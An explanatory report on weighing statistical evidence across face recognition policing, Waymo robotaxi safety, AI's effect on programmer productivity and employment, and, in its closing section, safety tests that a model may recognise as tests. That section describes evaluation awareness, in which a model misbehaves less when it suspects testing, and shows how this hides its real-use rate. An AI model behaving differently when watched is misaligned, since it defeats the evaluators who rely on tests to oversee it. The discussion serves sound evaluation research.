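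A rule can still be sensible when the error rate is unknown if it blocks a known cause of the harm and has few drawbacks. For example, since 2026, Indiana has barred police from holding a lineup for a suspect identified through face recognition unless they have other evidence against that person.

In a similar British case, described by Wilding and Booth, police arrested a man of South Asian heritage over a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he had never visited, after a search of stored photos wrongly matched him with another South Asian person. The National Physical Laboratory had found that the search tool for the Police National Database wrongly identified Black and Asian people more often than white people at some settings, according to Morning Star's *Tests reveals racial bias in police facial recognition technology*. The ICO, the UK's data regulator, complained in its *Statement on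 the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the police and the Home Office.

### Arrests as evidence of benefit

Police usually cite arrests to justify live face recognition. Essex Police counted 120 in their first 76 deployments, and the Home Office credits the cameras with more than 1,300 in London between January 2024 and September 2025. Some of those people were wanted for rape and other serious crimes, so the benefit in individual cases may be large. But arrest totals, like lists of wrongful arrests, lack a comparison with policing without the cameras. They do not show how many of these people the police would have found anyway, or what else the officers could have done with the time.

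The evidence on whether police face recognition reduces crime is weak. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says the Cambridge researchers found no noticeable effect on crime during or after Essex's deployments. But a van that spends a few hours in a town might reduce crime too little for such a study to detect. Computer Weekly's *Police facial recognition trials show little evidence of benefits* describes a comparison of trials in London, Wales, Berlin and Nice that also found no clear benefit. The British trials, however, ended by 2020 and used older software.

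Essex Police makes the narrower claim that the cameras find wanted people with less police time. A force could test this by randomly splitting a list of wanted people, putting half on the cameras' watchlist and looking for the other half by ordinary means. It could then compare arrests per officer-hour, including time spent at the camera van, and count mistaken stops in both groups.

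## Driverless cars: how many miles are enough?

The simplest way to judge the safety of driverless taxis is to divide their crashes by the miles they have driven. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes its mileage. It carries passengers in 15 American metropolitan areas in cars with nobody at the wheel, and by the end of June 2026 these cars had driven 271.3 million miles. That is enough to show that they have far fewer injury crashes per mile on city streets than human drivers do, but not enough to settle whether they have fewer fatal ones. The mileage is also little help in judging their safety on freeways (motorways), where California banned them in November 2026.

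### The arithmetic of rare deaths

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far a fleet must drive to prove itself. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet that drives n miles without a death could still have a death rate of up to about 3/n per mile. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than the human one, it must therefore drive this far without a death:

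miles needed ≈ 3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Even a fleet with half the death rate of human drivers would probably fail this test, because it would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

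A fleet must drive much farther to show a smaller improvement, for the same reason that the Kenyan trial needed more patients to detect a smaller effect. The table gives the distance a fleet must drive to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is below that of human drivers.

| Fleet's true death rate | Miles needed | Deaths expected at the human rate | Deaths expected from the fleet |
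|---|---|---|---|
| 80% below the human rate | about 580 million | 6 | 1 |
| 50% below | about 1.8 billion | 19 | 10 |
| 20% below | about 13 billion | 141 | 113 |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before selling them. Regulators require much less test driving than such proof would take. Rules that California approved in April 2026 require a company to drive 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to offer rides (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). A car that has no crashes in 50,000 miles could still have a true crash rate of 60 per million miles, about 18 times the rate of police-reported crashes for human-driven vehicles. The mileage requirement can therefore screen out only cars that crash very often.

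These calculations assume that the death rate stays the same, but developers keep changing the software. Waymo pools the miles from all its versions because splitting them would leave too few for each. Its total at the end of 2025 was 170.7 million, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so about a third of its miles date from the first half of 2026. A version that drove 30 million miles without a death, about two months' driving at that pace, could still have nine times the human death rate. Anyone who applies the pooled record to the current software assumes that the newer versions are no worse than the older ones.

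That assumption is usually reasonable, but updates do not always work. In late 2025 Waymo changed its software because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses. A year later the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began to examine whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The fix may still have helped, since the fleet had grown and people were watching it more closely, but it did not end the problem.

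### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table's counts and the confidence intervals are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's crashes but treat the human rate as exactly known.

| Outcome | Crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
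|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The difference between 3 serious crashes and 58 is far too large to be due to chance, even though 3 is a small number. A greater concern is that Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case "unknown" if it has not obtained the report. Three more serious crashes among the unknown cases would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

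Waymo's researchers have published peer-reviewed comparisons at 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that the first found 80% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. The current figure, based on 38 times as many miles as the first, is almost the same.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently reached a similar result in *Rise of the machines*. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by car insurers, and they studied 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Per million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes that people would probably have reported to the police, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% less common (68% to 89%), although this estimate depends on only 14 Waymo crashes.

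A study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo covered 25 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers in general. The reduction was 90% compared with people driving recent models, so Waymo's advantage has little to do with having newer cars.

### How to count human crashes

The figures for human drivers come from police records and traffic estimates, and the result depends heavily on how researchers match them to the robotaxis. During the years that Teoh and colleagues studied, companies had to report almost any contact, while people who scrape a bumper often don't report it to anyone. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes, or about 7.4 per million miles, a rate 83% higher than the one police recorded for human drivers.

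Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 64 of the 372 crashes qualified, and counting just those reduced Waymo's crash rate from nearly twice the human rate to less than a third of it. The judgment is subjective, but the 64 include 39 crashes that the researchers were unsure about and chose to count against Waymo.

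Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to allow for crashes that never reach the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of all injury crashes. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which if anything makes human drivers look better on those measures.

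Location can matter even more. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the difference. Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the streets its cars use most. Crashes are more common in the dense parts of a city. Waymo's method is the better match in principle. Both methods show a reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, 90% with Waymo's and 76% with the other.

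Some differences are impossible to adjust for because nobody has the necessary figures on human driving:

- **Speed.** Both comparisons leave out freeways, but 48% of Waymo's crashes in the study by Teoh and colleagues were on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Crashes on slow roads tend to be milder, which probably favours Waymo.
- **Darkness.** About 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo drives more at night, when crashes are more common, the comparison is unfair to Waymo.
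- **Weather.** The cities in the comparison get hardly any snow, so the results say little about driving in it.

A simple mistake with units can also reverse the result. In 2022 American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet's crash rate counts its own vehicles, so it should be compared with 3.3. If it were compared with 1.9, a robotaxi fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would look 1.7 times as dangerous.

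The human average also includes drivers who were drunk or looking at their phones. It is the right benchmark for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic, but beating it does not show that a robotaxi drives better than a sober and attentive person.

### Fault and empty seats

Waymo counts every crash its cars are in, whoever caused it. This avoids arguments about blame, and a crash still counts if a robotaxi brakes suddenly and is hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also hit from behind 40% less often, though that difference could be due to chance.

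Estimates of fault are less trustworthy than totals because the companies write the descriptions of their own crashes and often redact parts of them. Jang used a language model to analyze these descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other party, but the model classified it that way in only seven. The companies' wording may have led the model to classify the automated car as the one that was hit.

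About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven vehicles in how often crashes above a certain severity injure someone. But empty cars cannot explain most of Waymo's lower crash rate, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off airbags fell too, by 82%. Having fewer people at risk is also a real benefit, unless empty robotaxis add a lot of traffic.

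### Whether there is enough evidence on deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low for a statistical comparison. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied, but human drivers would have had about 1.1 over the same distance. A fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would therefore have had about a one-in-three chance of having none.

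Whether Waymo's 271 million miles are enough depends on the benchmark. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, the test requires 275 million miles without a death, so Waymo would fall just short even if it had caused none. Teoh and colleagues' figures imply a higher human rate, about 2.2 per 100 million miles, because they count every vehicle in a fatal crash and cover only city streets. At that rate, Waymo could pass with one fatal crash but not two. The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but the number of deaths alone cannot yet establish it.

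### What outsiders can check

Federal rules require companies to report crashes, but not mileage. Waymo publishes both, so outsiders can download its list of crashes, match them to the federal reports and redo the calculations. Police reports and insurance claims provide some independent evidence about the crashes, but outsiders have to trust Waymo's mileage. The company also chooses what to feature, and in June 2025 it changed its website to focus on the most severe outcomes (Waymo, 2025). These outcomes matter most and are the hardest to hide, but they also show some of the largest reductions. Outsiders can still download the figures for minor crashes.

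Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, published much less before it stopped driverless operations in October 2023. Teoh and colleagues judged that 41 of its driverless crashes were serious enough to report to the police, but they could not calculate a crash rate because they had no usable mileage data. If the cars had driven 10 million miles, 41 crashes would be about the human rate, but if they had driven two million, it would be five times the human rate. Cruise also did not fully report a crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and this failure led to a settlement with NHTSA.

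Jang tried to include such companies by comparing the types of crashes instead of their frequency. Crashes with no other vehicle and crashes while turning across oncoming traffic each made up a smaller share of crashes for automated cars than for human drivers. But a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix, so this method cannot show which company is safer. Driverless crashes are also hard to identify. Waymo enters "none" as the type of driver and Cruise entered a remote operator, so a search for "none" in the 2021–2024 data returned 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined.

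### New cities

Waymo's results are fairly consistent across the five areas in its comparison, with reductions in injury crashes ranging from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. This is good evidence that the cars would also do well in another warm American city if Waymo has prepared for it. The cars use only roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

Evidence on injury crashes in a new city can be collected quite quickly. If human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, which is Waymo's average benchmark, a fleet with an 82% lower rate would probably need less than two million miles to show that it was better. Evidence on serious injuries takes much longer to collect. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in its first 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over that distance, so Waymo's record could easily be luck.

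### California's freeway ban

Expanding to freeways is a larger change than expanding to a new city, and Waymo's published comparison does not cover freeways. Waymo began offering freeway rides to selected passengers in November 2025, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Waymo self-driving cars to hit Los Angeles, San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix* (2025). A year later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

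The DMV based the order on a few incidents. In early November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway near San Francisco, and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. Similar incidents had already led Waymo to stop freeway rides in May and issue a recall, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The earlier fix was evidently not enough, and Waymo has since suspended freeway rides nationwide and issued another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles. The recall documents list 11 incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

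Waymo's 95% reduction in serious crashes was measured on city streets, so it does not address the DMV's concern. A freeway crash rate would not have revealed the problem either, because none of the 11 incidents was a crash. But the DMV's evidence does not include how many closures the cars handled correctly or how often human drivers make the same mistake.

After the insurance institute's study, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge these cars by data from millions of miles, not by a single viral video. That is good advice for comparing overall safety. But a fault that recurs near people working on foot is a good reason to act before anyone is hurt, especially when the cars can take other roads.

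Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond correctly. Total mileage is a poor measure of this, because most freeway miles involve neither. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, and could count the closures the cars encounter. By the rule of three, 3,000 varied closures in a row without a mistake would show with 95% confidence that the cars fail at fewer than one in 1,000. If Waymo changed the relevant software partway through, it would have to restart the count.

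## Programmers: has AI made them faster, and has it cost them jobs?

In early 2025, AI tools slowed down a group of experienced programmers who believed the tools had sped them up. Newer tools probably save most programmers time, but estimates of the speedup range from a few percent to threefold. It is even harder to tell whether programmers have lost jobs because of AI. Among young Americans, employment in the occupations where AI can do the most work has fallen behind employment in other occupations, but other things besides AI also changed for these workers after 2022.

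### The trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers listed tasks that their own software projects needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

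| | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Forecast by the developers | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured in the trial | 19% more |

The measured effect was 19% more time with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but those tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. The 19% estimate adjusts for this difference.

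The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, and their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6). But they misjudged the difference AI made, which is harder to estimate because a developer does each task only once, with AI or without it, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way.

In METR's trial, Becker and colleagues had the developers define their tasks before each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Some earlier studies had counted lines of code or pull requests, and found gains of 14% to 51%. But an AI tool can produce longer code that does the same thing. Developers in METR's trial wrote 47% more lines with AI for each hour they had forecast the work would take, so counting lines would have shown a large gain even though they took longer.

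The result applies to developers who knew their projects extremely well, having worked on them for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and AI slowed them more on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues thought that the same tools could well speed up people starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code. They also expected better models to change the result for experts, and today's models are far better than those of early 2025.

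### Why the follow-up gave no clear answer

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more), though both intervals include zero.

For the returning developers, the change since the first trial is more informative than the second result alone. If the two estimates are independent, the difference between 19% more time and 18% less is about 2.3 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. But these ten developers chose to come back, so they are not a random sample of the original 16.

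METR itself considers the new estimates unreliable because of selection effects. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. To see how this affects the result, suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI. The other two are tedious but suit AI well, and take six hours by hand and two with AI.

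| | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten tasks | 28 | 18.4 | 34% |
| The eight tasks the developer submits | 16 | 14.4 | 10% |

The developer withholds the two tedious tasks because a coin flip could mean doing them by hand. The trial compares the other eight fairly and correctly finds a 10% saving on them, but that is less than a third of what AI saves this developer overall. A larger trial would only measure the 10% more precisely. One participant told METR about avoiding tasks like these, which AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand.

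Selection among people has the same effect, since the developers who gain most from AI have the most reason to stay out of the study. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the longest tasks, the average time without AI will look too short. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates.

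The 34% in the example may also be wrong. Without AI, the developer might never have done the tedious tasks, because they were not worth six hours each. In that case AI made tasks of modest value worth doing, rather than saving four hours on each. METR calls this the difference between a gain in speed and a gain in value, and an employer usually cares more about value.

Measuring time had also become harder. By late 2025, many developers used agents that could work alone for a while, and they often did something else in the meantime or ran several agents at once. If an agent spends an hour on one task while the developer works on another, the developer could reasonably record either an hour or a few minutes for the first task. Recording the hour makes AI look slower than it is, and recording only the few minutes makes it look faster.

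Randomising developers instead of tasks would remove developers' reason to withhold particular tasks. But even more people would probably refuse to take part if they might have to spend the whole study without AI. Paying more for a shorter experiment could help. METR has also tried giving everyone AI. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. They all had eight hours of active work to make the same model-training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

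Nobody in such an experiment has to give up AI, and counting only active hours avoids the problem of what people do while an agent runs. The result is good evidence that newer models help more on work of this kind. But the pilot used a single task, chosen so that a computer could measure success, and it does not show how fast people would have been without AI.

### How far to trust what programmers report

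METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and company founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also answered three questions about the value of their work, and the median reported increases were between 1.4 and 2 times.

A threefold speed-up means that a task takes 67% less time. In the 2025 trial, the developers' estimates were too optimistic by about 40 percentage points, and they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. That error comes from 16 people using older tools, so it would be a mistake to subtract 40 points from every later self-report. People may also find a large effect easier to notice than a small one.

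The survey may overstate the gains. METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier error, although they may also do different work. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could see published work from two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

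The trend may be more trustworthy than the figures themselves. METR asked the same question about two dates, and the median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. If people exaggerate by a constant factor, the ratio between the two answers is still right. But they gave both answers in 2026, and someone impressed by today's tools may remember the old ones as worse than they were. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would avoid this problem. For now, such surveys are good evidence that programmers find AI increasingly useful, but poor evidence of how much time it saves.

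### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

AI companies can observe their own programmers in much more detail. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its research organisation runs 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day that a person works. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this figure measures how long the agents run, not what they achieve. An agent that spends all night on a failed experiment raises it as much as one that succeeds. Fortune (2026) nevertheless described the figure as "more than three days of research output". OpenAI itself warns that research as a whole is probably speeding up less than its measures of activity.

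*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved code for running finished models.

How much time this saves depends on how long people spend giving instructions and checking the result. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and a failed attempt leaves nothing useful. If the AI succeeds 46% of the time, handing the task over saves 1.4 hours on average, before subtracting the time for instructions and checks. If those take half an hour, the person still saves nearly an hour on average, but if they take two hours, the person would have been faster alone. At a success rate of 25%, handing the task over saves time only if instructions and checks take less than 45 minutes.

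OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (November 2026) includes lines of code changed and experiments run among its measures of output. METR's first trial is a reason to be careful with lines of code as a measure, since its developers produced more lines while taking longer.

METR, an outside organisation, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and tried to measure the result of the work instead. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and is 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative,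 according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### More code and a little more software

Making software involves deciding what to build, reviewing the code and releasing it, as well as writing it. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that compared developers with and without AI tools. Coding activity rose by up to 180% with AI, but projects rose by 50% and releases by 30%. More apps reached the popular app stores, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match.

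Developers who adopt AI may be busier or more ambitious than those who do not, so part of each gain could be a selection effect. But selection would not easily explain why the gain shrinks so much from one stage to the next. The researchers attribute the shrinkage to the steps that people still do themselves. This fits METR's finding that project maintainers would reject many AI-written patches that pass automated tests.

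Data from CircleCI, which sells tools for automatically building and testing software, show an even sharper contrast. According to O'Reilly, a technology publisher, build-and-test runs rose by 59% across thousands of teams, but the median team had 7% fewer runs on its main branch, the version of the code from which it normally releases software. A team can combine several changes into one, so fewer runs do not prove that it delivered less.

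### Young workers in payroll records

Programmers can become faster without losing jobs. If each one produces 25% more, a company that wants the same amount of software needs 20% fewer programmers. But customers may order more software if it becomes cheaper, and if demand also grows by 25%, the company needs as many programmers as before. A trial that times individual tasks cannot show how employment changes, so economists look at employment records.

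The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), used data from the payroll company ADP. It followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. It sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed the work is to AI, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

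| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers in the sample | about +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth | about +4% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | about +10% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | about −11% |

The number of young workers has fallen 11% in occupations exposed to AI and risen 10% in less exposed ones. The first group is therefore about 19% smaller than if it had kept pace with the second (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young workers, not because more of them lost or left their jobs. Employment fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, but not in those where they mostly use it to support their own work.

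The 19% comes from comparing employment in two groups of occupations, and is not the share of young workers who lost a job to AI. Employment in the exposed group fell by 11%, and employment of all 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 2%. The comparison can also count the same person twice. If a graduate who would have become a programmer takes a warehouse job instead, employment is one lower in the exposed group and one higher in the other.

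The gap has grown from 15% in July 2025 to 19%. Earlier versions of the study gave headline figures of 13% and then 16%, but used a different method that adjusts for changes at each firm, so comparing the old 13% with the new 19% would exaggerate the growth. With the latest data, the older method still gives a gap in the same direction, but its results depend more on the researchers' choices.

### What "exposure to AI" measures

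Exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work a language model could speed up. The study's main measure uses ratings that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. They had GPT-4 rate each task listed in a US government database of occupations and used human ratings as a check. A task counts fully if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without making the result worse. It counts half if that would require extra software built around the model. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, of which four count fully and two count half, has an exposure of 0.5. Cleaners and plumbers are in the lowest fifth, nurses in the middle and software developers in the highest.

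These ratings do not measure whether anyone in the occupation uses AI, or whether employers hire fewer people because of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also used Anthropic's data on what people ask its model Claude to do. These data measure real use, but only of one company's product, and Anthropic used Claude to classify which conversations counted as automation. The results were similar with both measures and with five others.

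Because the measures agree, the gap is unlikely to come from a quirk in one set of ratings. But they all identify much the same jobs, mostly office work that often requires a degree. Anything else that made it harder for young graduates to find office jobs after 2022 would produce a similar pattern.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and taxes

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and firms tend to hire less when borrowing is expensive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. Among young workers, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI had fallen behind employment in the least exposed fifth by 17.9 percentage points before the adjustment and 17.8 after it. The adjustment may be too weak, because it relies on data from before 2020 that mostly reflect industries such as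 construction. The gap also kept widening after interest rates had peaked and begun to fall, which is stronger evidence that they were not the main cause.

Firms in exposed industries also hired heavily during the pandemic, and may have been correcting for this. Relative to the least exposed occupations, employment of young workers in the most exposed ones rose by about 13 points to a peak in mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by November 2022, only reversed the earlier rise. Over-hiring doesn't easily explain the other 17 points, which came later, but it may explain why Frank and colleagues (2026) found that jobs exposed to AI were already deteriorating before ChatGPT.

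From 2022, a tax change made programmers in particular more expensive by stopping American companies from deducting the full cost of developing software in the year they spent the money. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that the gap is about the same when they leave out computer occupations, and only slightly smaller when they leave out technology firms.

That is a good answer for exposed occupations in general, but not for programmers, because leaving them out of the data cannot show why firms hired fewer of them. Employment has fallen among young software developers too, and they are the group for whom over-hiring and the tax change are the most plausible explanations. In this respect, the case that AI has reduced hiring is weaker for programmers than for customer service staff, even though programmers use AI so much.

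Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation changes the result most. It shrinks the 18-point gap to 9 points. In the other sample of firms it shrinks the gap from 19 points to 6, and the remaining gap could be chance. The data fit two explanations. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that people learn from books and courses, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

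Remote work is another possible explanation, since it may make firms less willing to train beginners. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not find this in the payroll data, even when they followed the same method as closely as they could. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts, so the studies may disagree because their data differ.

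### Studies that find little effect

Several studies from 2025 found no widespread fall in employment in exposed occupations, and the payroll data to June 2026 show the same. This is consistent with the gap among young workers, because those aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample and even a large change in their employment barely moves the total. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) reported only small effects in Denmark.

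A large US census survey is a more serious challenge, because it covers the whole country and can be split by age. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of young workers was 13.2 points in the payroll data but 2.2 points in the survey, with an interval from 5.5 points to a small gap in the opposite direction. The results are close for professional, information and financial services, where both sources show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ mostly in education, health and public administration. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the difference, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the size of the payroll gap appears specific to their sample.

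The payroll sample includes only firms that survived for the whole period, and few have under ten employees. If new, small companies are hiring some of the young people that larger firms no longer take, the sample would miss those jobs. About 30% of the records lack a job title. The researchers fill in many of these from the worker's other records, which raises the measured fall in the most exposed fifth from 7% or 8% to 12%.

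Brynjolfsson and colleagues write in a summary of their results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is the cause. On this evidence, AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people for some office jobs, but the effect across the whole country could be much smaller than 19%.

### Data that could separate the explanations

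A randomised trial cannot settle whether AI has cost programmers jobs across an economy, because no government can keep AI from a random half of its firms for several years. Even if one could, the firms without AI would not show what happens in a world without AI. They would lose customers to faster competitors, or hire good programmers whom those competitors no longer wanted. METR's trials largely avoided this problem because using AI on one task had little effect on how long another task took.

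Frequently updated employment records for all workers, including their age and occupation, would be the next best evidence. They would show whether young people have moved to firms outside ADP's sample, but they would not be enough to separate the effect of AI from that of the tax change, because both affect the same occupations. To do that, researchers would also need to know which firms use AI, what they use it for, and when they started. If AI is the cause, hiring should fall at firms after they adopt it, and by more than at similar firms that don't use AI but face the same taxes and interest rates.

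Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not make this comparison with ADP's data because the firms are anonymous. They could compare states, and found that employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell most, by about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most. But those states may also have more of the technology companies that over-hired.

Even data on individual firms could mislead, because firms choose whether to adopt AI. A company in trouble may both buy AI tools and stop hiring to save money. A company may also stop hiring because its managers expect AI to do the work soon, so hiring falls before adoption. A software supplier could help researchers avoid these problems by giving a new AI tool to some of its business customers, chosen at random, a year before the others. Comparing how many beginners the two groups hired that year would show the tool's effect on such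 hiring at the firms that got it first, but not at their competitors or across the economy.

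## Safety tests that a model may recognise as tests

Before they release a model, developers want to know whether it will deceive people, ignore limits or do damage, so they stage situations in which it could. For example, a tester might ask a model to repair a program after leaving a password to another company's system where the model will find it, then check whether the model uses the password. If the model almost always leaves it alone, the tester infers that it will usually do the same in real use.

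This inference is weaker if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Most people keep to the speed limit during a driving test, so the examiner learns little about how they will drive a week later. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, or suspicion, that someone is testing it. It matters less in tests of ability, because suspicion does not help a model solve a problem that is too hard for it. But a safety test has to establish what a model will do, which the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, considers a much harder scientific problem than establishing what it can do.

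### How suspicion changes a score

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 10% when it does not. If s is the share of cases in which it suspects a test, then:

rate of misbehaviour = s × 1% + (1 − s) × 10%

| Share of cases in which the model suspects a test | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 90% | 1.9% |
| 96% | 1.4% |
| 100% | 1% |

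If the model suspects a test in 96% of staged cases but only 1% of real ones, the test measures a rate of 1.4%, while the rate in real use is 9.9%.

Comparisons between models can mislead in the same way. An older model with the same two rates would score 9.8% if it suspected a test in only 2% of staged cases. The newer model would look seven times as safe, although the two behave identically when they don't suspect a test.

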